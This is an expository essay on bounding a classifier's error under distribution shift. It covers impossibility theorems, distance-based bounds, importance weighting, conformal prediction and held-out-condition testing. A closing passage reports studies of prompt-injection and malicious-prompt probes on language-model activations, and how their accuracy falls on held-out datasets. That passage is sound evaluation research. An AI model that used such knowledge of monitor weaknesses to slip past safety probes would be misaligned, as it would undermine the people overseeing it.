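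Letting a classifier return several labels doesn't remove the difficulty. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study classifiers that return a list of plausible labels, which must include the correct one for at least a set share of the cases in each class. They compare two targets with the same inputs and the same labelled source data. In one, a class appears in a region where it is absent in the other. A method without target labels has to treat both alike, so it must either miss the class in the first target or include unnecessary labels in the second. A list of every label always includes the correct one but, like an error bound of 100%, gives the user no useful information.

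### Alternating points

The second world is possible even when deployed inputs closely resemble validated ones. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example in which the two look almost identical and the classifier still fails.

Suppose $2n$ points lie along a line, alternating between target and source, starting with a target point. The correct label is 0 for every source point and 1 for every target point. The available classifiers are thresholds, which output 1 below some position and 0 at or above it.

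In any interval, the number of source points and the number of target points differ by at most one, so the shares of all source points and all target points that fall in the interval differ by at most $1/n$. Intervals are compared because two thresholds disagree exactly on the interval between them. Covariate shift also holds, because no point appears in both sets, so no input has two different correct labels.

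A threshold at the far left labels every point 0 and fits the source perfectly. Any threshold that fits the source perfectly lies at or below the first source point, and only one target point lies below that. The classifier therefore gets at most one target point right, so its target error is at least $1-1/n$. With 1,000 points of each kind, the shares of source and target points in any interval differ by at most 0.1 percentage points, yet the target error is at least 99.9%.

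Ben-David and colleagues note that the example still works when the two sets share points, as long as the target points have very small weights in the source. If target points made up one in a million source cases, with their correct label of 1, a validation sample of 1,000 would contain none of them 99.9% of the time. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that realistic problems have so many possible inputs that the same one rarely turns up in both samples. Almost any pattern of labels is then consistent with covariate shift, so assuming covariate shift rules out very little.

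### Which pairs of assumptions fall short

Ben-David and colleagues consider three assumptions that people commonly make when they train a classifier for a target without target labels:

- The source and target inputs are similar, in that no region on which two of the available classifiers disagree has very different shares of the two.
- At least one of the available classifiers has a low error on both source and target.
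- Covariate shift holds.

Their theorems show that covariate shift is not enough to bound the error, even when combined with either similar inputs or a classifier that does well on both the validation and deployment data. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and such a classifier are enough together. Covariate shift therefore can't replace either assumption, and it isn't needed when both hold.

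Both proofs use two worlds. For the first pair, both worlds have the alternating points, but all target labels are 1 in one world and 0 in the other. A learning method receives the same data in both worlds, so it produces the same classifier. That classifier gets each target point right in one world and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one is 50% or more. The theorems are about training, but the same sum applies to a finished classifier, so no bound below 50% on its target error is valid in both worlds.

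In the second pair, the source cases are spread evenly between 0 and 100. Those between 97 and 99 have the label 0, and all others have the label 1. The target cases all lie between 99 and 100, alternating with the source cases there. If the target labels are all 1, predicting 1 below a threshold of 100 is right on every target case and on 98% of source cases. If they are all 0, predicting 1 below a threshold of 97 and 0 above it is right on every target case and on 99% of source cases. A good classifier exists either way, but we can't tell from the available data which one it is.

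A popular correction, which gives more weight to the source cases that most resemble the target, can fail in the same set-up. It favors the cases between 99 and 100 and learns to answer 1 there, so it is right about every target case in the first world and wrong about every one in the second. A method that ignores the target inputs picks the threshold at 97 and gets the opposite result in each world.

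Unlabelled data can be used to check only one assumption in the sufficient pair, that the inputs are similar. Checking whether a single classifier would do well on both source and target requires target labels. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) describes methods that inspect unlabelled target inputs and either refuse to produce a classifier, if they detect a shift, or produce one with an error guarantee. But the guarantee still depends on the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on the two distributions, as does the guarantee in a follow-up paper, *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025).

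Unlabelled data can help when stronger assumptions hold. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, describe settings in which unlabelled data reduce the required number of labelled source cases to the usual number for ordinary learning. However, the total number of cases, labelled and unlabelled, can still grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

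### The case for simple rules

A defender of the 1.7% figure can fairly object that nobody picks the diagnoses at a new hospital to make the classifier fail. Real labels follow rules, simple rules are more likely than complicated ones, and a classifier that has found a simple rule in ten hospitals will probably be right in an eleventh.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) examines the theorem that every learning method averages 50% accuracy on unseen cases in a two-class problem if every possible labelling is equally likely. Almost all of those labellings have no pattern, so they can't be described more briefly than by listing every label. But Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below the length of such a list, which would be practically impossible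 if the labels were random. They also found that networks designed for images could learn from unrelated tables of data, such as records of airline delays.

If we assume that each extra bit in a rule's description halves its probability, a rule that needs 20 more bits to describe an exception for new hospitals is about a million times less likely than the same rule without the exception. This is a serious argument against the second world, but it doesn't help if two short rules agree in the tested conditions and disagree elsewhere. The alternating points show how easily this happens, since "odd-numbered points are 1 and even-numbered points are 0" is a short rule.

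Lattimore and Hutter (2011), who favour simplicity as a general principle, give a clear example of this problem in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*. There are 16 inputs, the four-digit binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, and the correct label of each is its first digit. A learner sees the labels of the first eight, which are all 0. The simplest rule that fits is probably "always 0", and it is wrong on all eight remaining inputs. If coin tosses decide which inputs the learner sees, the learner will very likely find the right rule. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the simplest fitting rule makes few errors when the labelled cases are a suitably random selection and the true rule is simple. They think even the best method is unlikely to do well without good training data. The developers have no such random selection of labelled cases from untested conditions.

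A preference for simplicity can even cause the failure. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, consider a learner that must recognise strings made of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s. If it trains on strings of up to four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. Memorising these two can be simpler than learning to count, but a learner that does so will reject every longer string that qualifies. The standard guarantee for a short rule that fits the data does not cover this case, because it applies only to new cases from the same distribution. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, argue that the effect of this preference depends on the amount of training data. With few training cases, it can favour a shortcut, such as recognising water birds by the water behind them. With more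 data, it can protect against complicated cues that work only in familiar settings, though with enough data a network may learn those as well. In their experiments with coloured digits, the features that networks relied on changed with the amount of data much as this account predicts.

We can turn the appeal to simplicity into a theorem by stating what it assumes. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, assume that the true rule is the simplest one that fits the source, by a chosen measure of simplicity. They prove that if it is simpler than every rival by a fixed margin, a method that penalises complexity will find it given enough source data and will then predict well on the target. In a small experiment supporting the assumption, a network that learned to copy its input near four corners of a cube also copied it correctly near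 the other four. About 110 networks that they deliberately trained to go wrong at the new corners generally had larger weights, which was their measure of complexity. This is decent evidence that the assumption sometimes holds, but they chose both the task and the wrong answers, and the assumption is false in the example with four-digit numbers.

Another option is to assign probabilities to the possible worlds and consider the average error instead of the worst case. Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, calculate the lowest average error that any method can achieve given those probabilities. In one example, a line through the centre of a circle separates two classes, and every angle of the line is equally likely. The learner knows all the labels on one quarter of the circle. It can then label the opposite quarter without error, because each point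 there has the opposite label to the point across the circle. On an adjacent quarter, the lowest average error is 12.5%, even though that quarter is closer to the labelled one. These figures follow from the assumed probabilities, which Dong and colleagues admit are often hard to specify in practice.

An average over possible worlds is also weaker than a bound, because the actual error rate can be well above the average. Suppose the developers in the running example believe there is a 90% chance that the classifier's error rate in untested conditions is 1%, as in validation, and a 10% chance that it is 50%. If the true rate in the tested conditions is 1%, the expected error rate in deployment is about 1.5%, but the actual rate is 5.9% if the rate in untested conditions is 50%. The 90% came from the developers' judgement, and the ten errors in validation would have been just as likely whether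 the error rate in untested conditions was 1% or 50%. For a spam filter, the premise that nobody is trying to defeat the classifier is also wrong, because spammers rewrite their messages until they get through.

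## Extending the bound by assuming a limit on the change

A bound can cover untested conditions if we assume a limit on how far deployment differs from validation. Researchers have proposed several such limits, which give very different bounds. Let $S$ be the source distribution, which in the running example is an equal mix of the ten tested conditions, and let $T$ be the target distribution. The 95% bound on the source error, $b$, is 1.7%. The 95% confidence level accounts only for bad luck in drawing the validation cases, not for the chance that the assumption about $T$ is false.

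### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(S,T)=\sup_A\,\big|S(A)-T(A)\big|$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no cases in common, where a case is an input together with its correct label. One possible event is that the classifier gets the case wrong. Its probability is the source error under $S$ and the target error under $T$, so

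$$\mathrm{err}_T\le \mathrm{err}_S+\mathrm{TV}(S,T)$$

With a distance of 0.1, the bound in the running example is 11.7%. The distance alone can't give a tighter bound, because the only change from source to target might be that a tenth of the cases, all of which the classifier got right, were replaced by cases it gets wrong.

The result is close to the 11.5% that followed from the untested share alone, because the distance is exactly 0.1 when a tenth of deployed cases are unlike anything in the tested conditions and the rest keep the validation mix. The 11.5% is slightly lower because that calculation accounts for the new cases replacing some that the classifier got wrong, as well as some it got right.

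A change in the mix of tested conditions also increases the distance. Suppose one condition supplies 40% of the deployed cases that come from tested conditions, and so 36% of all deployed cases, up from 10% in validation. The distance can then be as high as 0.36, which makes the bound 37.7%. Separate bounds for each condition give about 20% for the same deployment, even if that one condition produced all ten errors. For an untested condition on its own, the distance usually gives no useful bound. If scans from a new machine are easy to recognise, the distance is close to 1 and the bound is close to or above 100%.

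*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives a version of this bound that uses twice the total variation distance, so the same change would add 20 points instead of 10. The distance is doubled because the proof counts both the inputs that become more common and those that become rarer, although only an increase can add errors. The distance compares only inputs, so the bound includes a separate term for how often the source and target labelling rules disagree. Leaving out that term requires assuming covariate shift.

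Ben-David and colleagues note that finite samples cannot give an accurate estimate of this distance for arbitrary distributions. Two samples of photographs from the same camera would have no image in common, so comparing them directly would give an estimate of 1. Data can still show that an assumed distance is too small. If some rule flags 40% of deployed inputs and 5% of validation inputs, the distance is at least 0.35, apart from sampling error. Developers can search for such a rule by training a second classifier to distinguish deployed inputs from validation inputs and checking it on fresh inputs. If they find none, the distance may still be large. The search may have missed a difference between the inputs, and it cannot detect a change in labels alone.

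### A limit on the density ratio

Another option is to limit how much more common any input can become. The density ratio is $w(x)=p_T(x)/p_S(x)$, and the assumption is that it never exceeds some number $M$. Under covariate shift, the classifier's chance $e(x)$ of being wrong on input $x$ is the same in source and target. Therefore

$$\mathrm{err}_T=\sum_x p_T(x)\,e(x)=\sum_x w(x)\,p_S(x)\,e(x)\le M\,\mathrm{err}_S$$

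With $M=3$, the bound in the running example is 5.1%. The worst case is that every error falls on inputs that become three times as common.

Because the source error is low, multiplying it by 3 raises the bound less than adding even a modest distance does. A ratio of 3 allows drastic changes, such as a third of the source inputs tripling in frequency while the rest disappear. The total variation distance would then be 0.67, and the bound based on it would be about 68%.

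But even a tiny change can break the limit on the ratio. *Notes on "Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting"* (2012), a blog post on statistical theory, describes two bell curves with the same spread and centres 0.05 standard deviations apart. The curves are almost indistinguishable, but their ratio grows without limit in the tail, so no value of $M$ is large enough. Their total variation distance is only about 0.02, which would give a bound of 3.7%.

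The ratio gives a useful bound for a new mix of tested conditions. A condition that rises from 10% to 40% of cases becomes four times as common, so the error rate for the new mix is at most 4 × 1.7%, or 6.8%. This is lower than the 9.5% that Hoeffding's inequality gave for the same mix, and it holds whichever condition produced the errors. The bound does not require covariate shift, provided the cases within each condition stay the same.

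For untested conditions, the assumption is much stronger. If an input never occurs in the source, its ratio is infinite. Assuming a ratio of at most 3 for the whole deployment therefore means assuming that everything the new hospitals produce also occurs in the old ones, at least a third as often. That might be reasonable for messages from a new group of email users, but probably not for images from a new type of scanner. (A classifier that abstains wherever the ratio is high can keep $M$ small for the cases it accepts.)

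Unlabelled inputs can show that the limit is wrong if they reveal a group more than $M$ times as common in deployment as in validation, but they can't confirm the limit, because a group that exceeds it may be too rare to appear in either sample. Checking the covariate shift assumption requires labels.

### Weighting the validation cases

If the developers know the ratio for each validation case, they don't have to assume the worst. They can count each error in proportion to its ratio, a method called importance weighting:

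$$\widehat{\mathrm{err}}_T=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m w(x_i)\,\mathbf 1[c(x_i)\ne y_i]$$

An error on an input that is twice as common in deployment as in validation counts twice. Under covariate shift, this estimate is right on average, because multiplying $p_S(x)$ by $w(x)$ gives $p_T(x)$.

Any single estimate may be far off, though. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri, in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, show that the weights have an average of 1 and a variance of

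$$\sum_x \frac{p_T(x)^2}{p_S(x)}-1$$

which is large when common target inputs are rare in the source. If no weight exceeds $M$, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of $M\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2m}$. For 1,000 cases and $M=3$, that is 12.9 percentage points, so the resulting bound is worse than the 5.1% from simple multiplication.

Cortes and colleagues also prove a finer bound that accounts for how much the weighted errors vary. In the running example, this bound is about 4.4% if the weighted error is 1%, and about 7% if it is 3%. With so few errors, knowing the weights may not help much. The finer bound matters more when a few weights are very large. If the largest weight is 30 but the average squared weight is 2, a simple form of the finer bound has a margin of 17 points, compared with 129 for Hoeffding's.

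The variance is sometimes infinite. For two bell curves with the same centre, it is finite only if the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. Cortes and colleagues tested both sides of this limit by training linear classifiers on points in a plane with importance weights. Training succeeded when the source's standard deviation was 0.75 times the target's, but at 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 training cases. A narrow source rarely produces points in the outer regions where many target cases lie, and the few it does produce there get enormous weights.

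Weighting can't make up for a complete absence of source cases. In the running example, suppose the untested conditions produce inputs that never occur in the tested ones. The correct weight for each validation case is then 0.9, since tested conditions supply 90% of the deployed cases. The weighted error is 0.9%, lower than the unweighted 1%, because the formula in effect counts the untested cases as free of errors. If the developers rescale the weights to average 1, they get 1% again, which amounts to assuming that the error rate is the same in untested and tested conditions. An average weight below 1 would be a warning sign that cases are missing, but a method that forces the average to 1 removes it.

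In practice, the developers must also estimate the weights. According to the blog post, this is as hard as estimating a probability density, which is very difficult for inputs with many dimensions, such as images. Some methods estimate the ratio of the two densities directly, without estimating each density first, but they still learn only from the sampled inputs.

### Hellinger distance

The Hellinger distance $H$ is another measure between 0 and 1:

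$$H^2(S,T)=1-\sum_z\sqrt{p_S(z)\,p_T(z)}$$

where $z$ stands for an input with its label. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use it to bound the error of any classifier, without needing to know how the classifier works inside.

Their proof uses matrices, but there is a geometric way to get the same formula. Treat the numbers $\sqrt{p_S(z)}$ as the coordinates of an arrow, with one coordinate for each possible case. Their squares add up to 1, so the arrow has length 1, and the error rate is the part of that sum that comes from misclassified cases. If $\alpha$ is the angle between the arrow and the space of arrows with no errors, then $\mathrm{err}_S=\sin^2\alpha$. The target has an arrow of its own, at an angle $\theta$ to the source's, where $\cos\theta=1-H^2$. The target's arrow can be at most $\alpha+\theta$ away from the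 space with no errors, so

$$\mathrm{err}_T\le\sin^2(\alpha+\theta)$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 90 degrees.

Suppose again that 10% of deployed cases are unlike anything in the source and the rest keep the validation mix. The Hellinger distance is then $\sqrt{1-\sqrt{0.9}}$, or about 0.23, and $\theta$ is 18.4 degrees. A source error of 1.7% corresponds to an $\alpha$ of 7.5 degrees, so the bound is $\sin^2(25.9^\circ)$, or 19.1%. This is higher than the 11.7% from total variation because a Hellinger distance of 0.23 also allows other changes, including one that makes the existing errors eleven times as common. For a slight change spread over many inputs, the Hellinger bound can be lower. For the two nearly identical bell curves, the Hellinger bound is 2.4% and the total variation bound is 3.7%.

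These figures use the binomial bound of 1.7% as the source error, which is enough when each prediction is scored only as right or wrong. Weber and colleagues also provide a finite-sample certificate for any loss with a known maximum. It combines upper limits on the average loss and its standard deviation, and splits the allowed chance of failure equally between them. As printed, however, their combined formula reduces to the observed average when the distance is zero, with no margin for sampling error, so it is safer to put the two upper limits into their original theorem.

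Weber and colleagues calculated certified limits on error, with 99% confidence, for several large networks, including one that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They then made 100,000 random changes to the class proportions of an image collection and a set of Yelp reviews. The measured errors stayed within the certified limits, though the limits were clearly higher than the errors.

In another experiment, the bound almost equalled the classifier's actual error. The classifier was trained to tell the digits 0 to 4, coloured green, from the digits 5 to 9, coloured red. It learned the colours and failed when they were swapped. If such a classifier makes no errors on the source and gets every swapped digit wrong, its error on a mixture of the two equals the share of swapped digits. The formula gives exactly that share, so any smaller bound would be invalid.

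Weber and colleagues knew the distances in these experiments because they had created the changes themselves. For real deployments, they describe estimating the Hellinger distance from data as largely an open problem. Label shift is an exception, because the distance then depends only on the proportions of the classes, which developers may know. Otherwise, developers have to judge the distance themselves, and few people have any intuition about whether new hospitals are 0.1 or 0.4 away from the old ones.

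### Counting only the differences that matter to a family of classifiers

Total variation distance takes account of every possible event, including many that have nothing to do with the classifier's errors. Ben-David and colleagues consider only the regions where two classifiers from a chosen family disagree. The family might contain all linear classifiers, for example. They define the divergence as

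$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h,h'}\big|\Pr_S(h\ne h')-\Pr_T(h\ne h')\big|$$

and prove that every classifier $c$ in the family satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}_T(c)\le\mathrm{err}_S(c)+\tfrac12 d(S,T)+\lambda,\qquad \lambda=\min_h\big[\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\mathrm{err}_T(h)\big]$$

The last term, $\lambda$, is the joint error. It is the sum of the source and target errors of $h^*$, the classifier that minimizes this sum.

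The proof starts with the target cases that $c$ gets wrong. On each one, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two classifiers disagree, so the target error of $c$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the rate at which they disagree on the target. That rate is at most $\tfrac12 d$ higher than on the source. On the source, they disagree only when at least one is wrong, so they disagree at most as often as their two source errors combined. Adding these up gives the bound. In the running example, if half the divergence is 0.1 and the joint error is 2%, the target error is at most 13.7%.

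The alternating points from the impossibility results show why the formula needs $\lambda$. The source error there is zero and the divergence is tiny, so $\lambda$ has to account for nearly all of the target error. It is large enough to do so because no threshold has low error on both sets of points.

Measuring $\lambda$ usually takes labelled target data, as *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes. Ben-David and colleagues add that anyone with enough of this data to estimate $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) shows how to replace $\lambda$ with the smaller of two errors, the source labelling rule's error on the target and the target labelling rule's error on the source. But both errors still depend on the target's labelling rule.

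Choosing a larger family doesn't solve the problem. A family with more classifiers is more likely to contain one that does well on both distributions, which reduces $\lambda$, but it also contains more pairs that might disagree, which increases the divergence. If the family contains every possible classifier, half the divergence equals the total variation distance between the two input distributions.

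The divergence is easier to study, because it depends only on inputs. Ben-David and colleagues estimate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The better this classifier does, the larger the divergence. But finding the best linear classifier for this task is computationally intractable, so their estimate may be too low, and a valid bound needs an estimate at least as high as the true divergence. The margin for sampling error is also large. For the linear classifiers in their experiments, which used 1,600 features, reducing the margin to ten percentage points would take about 100 million unlabelled cases from each distribution.

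The experiment classified Amazon reviews as positive or negative, with clothing as the target and other products as sources, using between 5,000 and 6,000 reviews per product type. The term $\lambda$ was ignored on the reasonable grounds that one list of positive and negative words should work for most products. For books and DVDs, the estimated distance alone was well above 0.5, so the bound was worse than the error rate of a coin toss. Still, training on more distant products led to higher error on clothing reviews. The divergence therefore seems more useful for comparing possible sources than for bounding the error.

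### Smoothness

So far we have measured the size of a change by how often cases occur. If we can measure the distance between individual cases, we can instead assume that the classifier's loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The loss on a deployed case within $r$ of a tested one is then at most $L\times r$ higher than the loss on the tested case.

To extend this to averages, we have to pair deployed cases with tested ones so that every tested case is used equally often. Otherwise, many deployed cases could be paired with the same few errors. The smallest possible average distance between paired cases is the Wasserstein distance, $W$, and the average loss rises by at most $L\times W$.

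The usual error count jumps from 0 to 1 when an input crosses the boundary between two classes, however small the step, so no finite $L$ works. The bound instead needs a loss that changes gradually and is never lower than the error count. One such loss uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The loss is 1 when the margin is zero or negative, and falls linearly to 0 as the margin rises to a chosen value $\gamma$. If the margin changes by at most $K$ per unit of distance, then $L=K/\gamma$.

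Suppose 20 of the correct answers in the running example have margins below $\gamma$. Counting these and the ten errors as full losses gives 30 losses in 1,000 cases, and a 95% bound of 4.0% on the average loss. If $L$ is 0.1 and $W$ is 0.5, the target error is at most 9.0%. A larger $\gamma$ would make the loss smoother but penalise more correct answers.

$L$ is hard to find for neural networks. Weber and colleagues note that calculating it exactly is NP-hard for a common type of network, so no known method is fast for all large examples. In their comparison on artificial data, two certificates that relied on smoothness became looser as the networks grew, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed.

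The choice of distance also matters, because two scans of the same patient on different machines can differ in nearly every pixel, while a small tumour changes only a few. The correct label also has to stay the same between paired cases, or the loss can jump even when the classifier's scores barely move. This can happen in the alternating example, where each target point can be as close as we like to a source point with the opposite label.

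Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, deal with this by adding a term for changes in the labels:

$$\mathrm{loss}_T\le\mathrm{loss}_S+L_hL'_\ell\,W+L_\ell\,C$$

$W$ is a variant of the Wasserstein distance between the inputs, and $C$ is the average difference between the labels of paired cases. $L_h$ describes how quickly the classifier's output changes with the input, $L'_\ell$ how quickly the loss changes with the output, and $L_\ell$ how quickly the loss changes with the label. Earlier bounds compared the source and target labelling rules at the same input. Chen and Xia point out that this comparison is meaningless where the source has no cases, because the source rule could be anything there. Comparing paired inputs avoids this problem.

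Their algorithm, DataShifts, estimates $W$ and $C$ from samples. The simplest estimate of $W$ is much too high when inputs have many features, because even two samples from the same distribution lie far apart. With 20 features, halving this excess can require about a million times as many cases. Chen and Xia split each sample in two and use the distance between the halves to remove the excess. The corrected estimate of $W$ may be accurate, but it is not an upper limit, so DataShifts only estimates the bound.

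DataShifts needs labelled cases from both the source and the target to estimate $C$. It can therefore help explain why a classifier did worse in a new condition, but it can't bound the error in a condition with no labelled cases. Chen and Xia describe their method as enabling error prediction before deployment, which is true only if someone has already labelled cases from the target, and the developers could then count the errors directly.

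Their main test on real data used about 9,000 mutated enzymes from 180 families. They trained a network on the largest family to predict a transition temperature, then applied it to each of the other 179. The estimated bounds followed the actual errors closely, but this was a regression task, in which all the loss constants equal 1. For a two-class classifier, they give constants for the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. If these probabilities lie between 1% and 99%, $L'_\ell$ is 100. A shift in inputs for which $L_hW$ is 0.01 then adds 1.0 to the bound on the loss. Since every wrong answer has a cross-entropy of at least 0.69, the bound on the error rate is above 100%.

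### Conformal prediction

Some classifiers, like those Han and colleagues studied, return a set of labels. Conformal prediction chooses these sets so that they contain the correct label with a stated probability, such as 90%, for any classifier. The developers first give each case in a labelled calibration set a score for how poorly the correct label fits the classifier's output. With 1,000 calibration cases, they use the 901st lowest score as the threshold. For a new input, the system returns every label that scores no higher than the threshold.

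The 90% guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that all orderings of the 1,000 calibration cases and the new case are equally likely. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,001, so it falls within the threshold at least 90% of the time. A case from an untested condition is generally not exchangeable with the calibration cases. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) cites a theorem that the loss of coverage is at most the total variation distance between the distributions of calibration and deployment scores. A distance of 0.1 lowers the guarantee from 90% to 80%.

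Lee studied how much coverage eight classifiers lost during the COVID-19 pandemic. The classifiers predicted details of business orders, such as payment terms or the responsible sales office. Lee trained them on data from before February 2020, calibrated their prediction sets on data from February to July with a target of 90% coverage, and tested them on later orders. Lee repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

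Coverage for payment terms fell from 90.8% to 13.7%, while coverage for the sales office stayed at 99.9%. Coverage fell by more than 70 points for both shipping conditions and sales groups, and by between 8.5 and 18.5 points for the other four tasks. Every calibration set had more than 35,000 cases, so small samples can't explain these losses. The passage of time alone can't explain them either, because coverage fell far less in a similar test that used only pre-pandemic data. At least two of the three worst classifiers relied heavily on a document number, and the training and test periods had only about 2% of these numbers in common.

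Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but their results had almost no correlation with the loss of coverage (0.19 at most). One test trained a classifier to tell the two periods apart, and the classifier was right more than 99.9% of the time. The total variation distance between the two periods' input distributions was therefore close to 1 in every task, including the sales-office task, where coverage hardly changed. A limit on this distance would not have separated the harmless shifts from those that sharply reduced coverage.

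Lee found that a classifier's dependence on its most important feature was a better predictor of the loss of coverage. Across 16 tasks, including eight from outside the original dataset, the rank correlation between the two was 0.85. But the predictor worked much less well for random forests and neural networks, and its warning threshold came from only eight tasks.

Lee also tried adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the threshold as correct labels arrive during deployment. It restored 47 to 72 points of coverage in the three worst tasks, but the prediction sets for sales groups grew to include 74% to 89% of the 459 possible labels.

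The percentages for the running example depend on the limits chosen here for illustration, so a lower figure does not mean a better method:

| Assumption | Bound, with the example's figure | Data needed | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation distance is at most $v$ | $b+v$; 11.7% for $v=0.1$ | Labelled source cases; $v$ comes from judgement | A group of cases whose share changes by more than $v$ |
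| Covariate shift, with a density ratio of at most $M$ | $M\times b$; 5.1% for $M=3$ | Labelled source cases; $M$ comes from a known mix or from judgement | A group of inputs more than $M$ times as common, or a different correct label for the same input |
| Hellinger distance is at most $H$ | $\sin^2(\alpha+\theta)$; 19.1% for $H=0.23$ | Labelled source cases; $H$ comes from known class shares or from judgement | Shares of known groups that are already further apart than $H$ |
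| Divergence is at most $d$ and joint error at most $\lambda$ | $b+\tfrac12d+\lambda$; 13.7% for $\tfrac12d=0.1$ and $\lambda=2\%$ | Labelled source cases, unlabelled inputs from both distributions, and target labels for $\lambda$ | Two classifiers whose rate of disagreement changes by more than $\tfrac12d$, or target labels that no classifier in the family can fit along with the source |
| Loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, over a distance of at most $W$ | Bound on a smooth loss plus $L\times W$; 9.0% for $L=0.1$ and $W=0.5$ | Labelled source cases, unlabelled target inputs, and a limit on $L$ | Close neighbours with different correct labels, or inputs further away than assumed |
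| New cases are exchangeable with calibration cases | The set omits the correct label at most 10% of the time | Labelled calibration cases | Detectable shift in the inputs, or coverage clearly below 90% on labelled deployed cases |

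## Testing on whole conditions held out of training

Most of the limits on change that these bounds use come from judgement. Developers with labelled cases from several conditions can also collect evidence on how well a classifier performs in a new condition, by keeping all the cases from one condition out of training and testing on them.

In leave-one-condition-out testing, the developers group their labelled cases by condition, train a classifier on every group but one, and count its errors on the group they left out. They repeat this for each group, so ten conditions produce ten classifiers and ten error rates. If training takes a lot of compute, they can leave out two or three conditions at a time. They must also keep the left-out group out of other choices, such as where to set the threshold, or it is no longer a new condition for the classifier.

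Suppose the developers in the running example also have training cases from their ten conditions. They train ten new classifiers on nine conditions each, and test each one on the 100 validation cases from the condition left out of its training. Nine of the tests produce 2 errors each and one produces 30. The mean error rate is 4.8%, and the standard deviation across conditions is 8.9 percentage points. The developers should report all ten rates, because the mean alone would hide the 30% error rate in one condition. *ScaFE* (2026), a study of scar classification, lists the results for its three hospitals separately for this reason.

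The spread can also differ between two outputs of the same system. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) covers 1,945 people at eight research centres, with each centre left out of training once. The system's survival predictions ordered 90% to 97% of patient pairs correctly at every centre. Its predictions of the starting level of each patient's trajectory explained 62% of the variation at one centre and 3% at another, and this difference was unrelated to the size of the centre.

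### What to hold out

Ordinary cross-validation splits the cases at random, regardless of condition. For example, it may divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, so every condition appears in both the training and test data. A classifier can therefore score well by recognising the condition. If one hospital sends mostly sick patients and stamps its name on every X-ray, the stamp predicts sickness as well in the test data as in the training data. X-rays from a new hospital lack that stamp, so the classifier can't rely on it there. *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims* (2026) lists hospital identity, text markers and image processing among the features that medical models can exploit in this way. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) gives the same reason for expecting random splits to overestimate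 performance on heart recordings from a new source.

Many medical studies keep all of a patient's data in either the training set or the test set, which may not be enough. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization* (2026), the task was to recognise Parkinson's disease from people's gait. No participant appeared in both sets, but every part of the data contained patients from one site and people without the disease from another. Site alone predicted the diagnosis at least as well as the gait measurements did, and adding gait to site and demographics did not improve the predictions.

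The right grouping depends on how deployment will differ from the available data. If the classifier will move to new hospitals, the groups should be hospitals. The developer of an early Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis from health records, reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) cites a later study by Wong and colleagues that measured 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations, although the two studies may differ in more than the hospital. If the scanner will change, the groups should be scanners. If the classifier will run for years, the developers can train on early cases and test on later ones, as Lee did with business orders from before and during the pandemic.

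The held-out groups can also be kinds of case, and related cases then have to stay in the same group. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) holds out one of eight scenario types at a time, along with all its variants. It runs the Chinese and English versions separately so that no translation of a test case appears in training. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) holds out whole applications, for example by training on banking and Slack and testing on travel and workspace.

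Holding out an application does not remove every easy clue, because the attacks and the harmless cases may differ in other ways. Even in familiar applications, the median AUROC in that study fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the harmless cases were clean twins of the attacks.

### Fomin's test on 18 datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, applied the procedure to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as requests for dangerous information or instructions hidden in an email. They are probes, classifiers that take as input a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Fomin collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets and merged two datasets that share the same password-guarding task, leaving 17 groups.

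In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, a probe on the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. On the official test sets that accompany six of the datasets, its AUROC was 0.997. With whole datasets held out, it fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs in which the probe rated a harmless prompt more suspicious than a malicious one rose from 0.4% in cross-validation to 8.8%. Across four language models, Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between cross-validation and testing on held-out datasets. All four probes scored above 0.99 in cross-validation, so those scores did not show which probes would do worst on held-out datasets.

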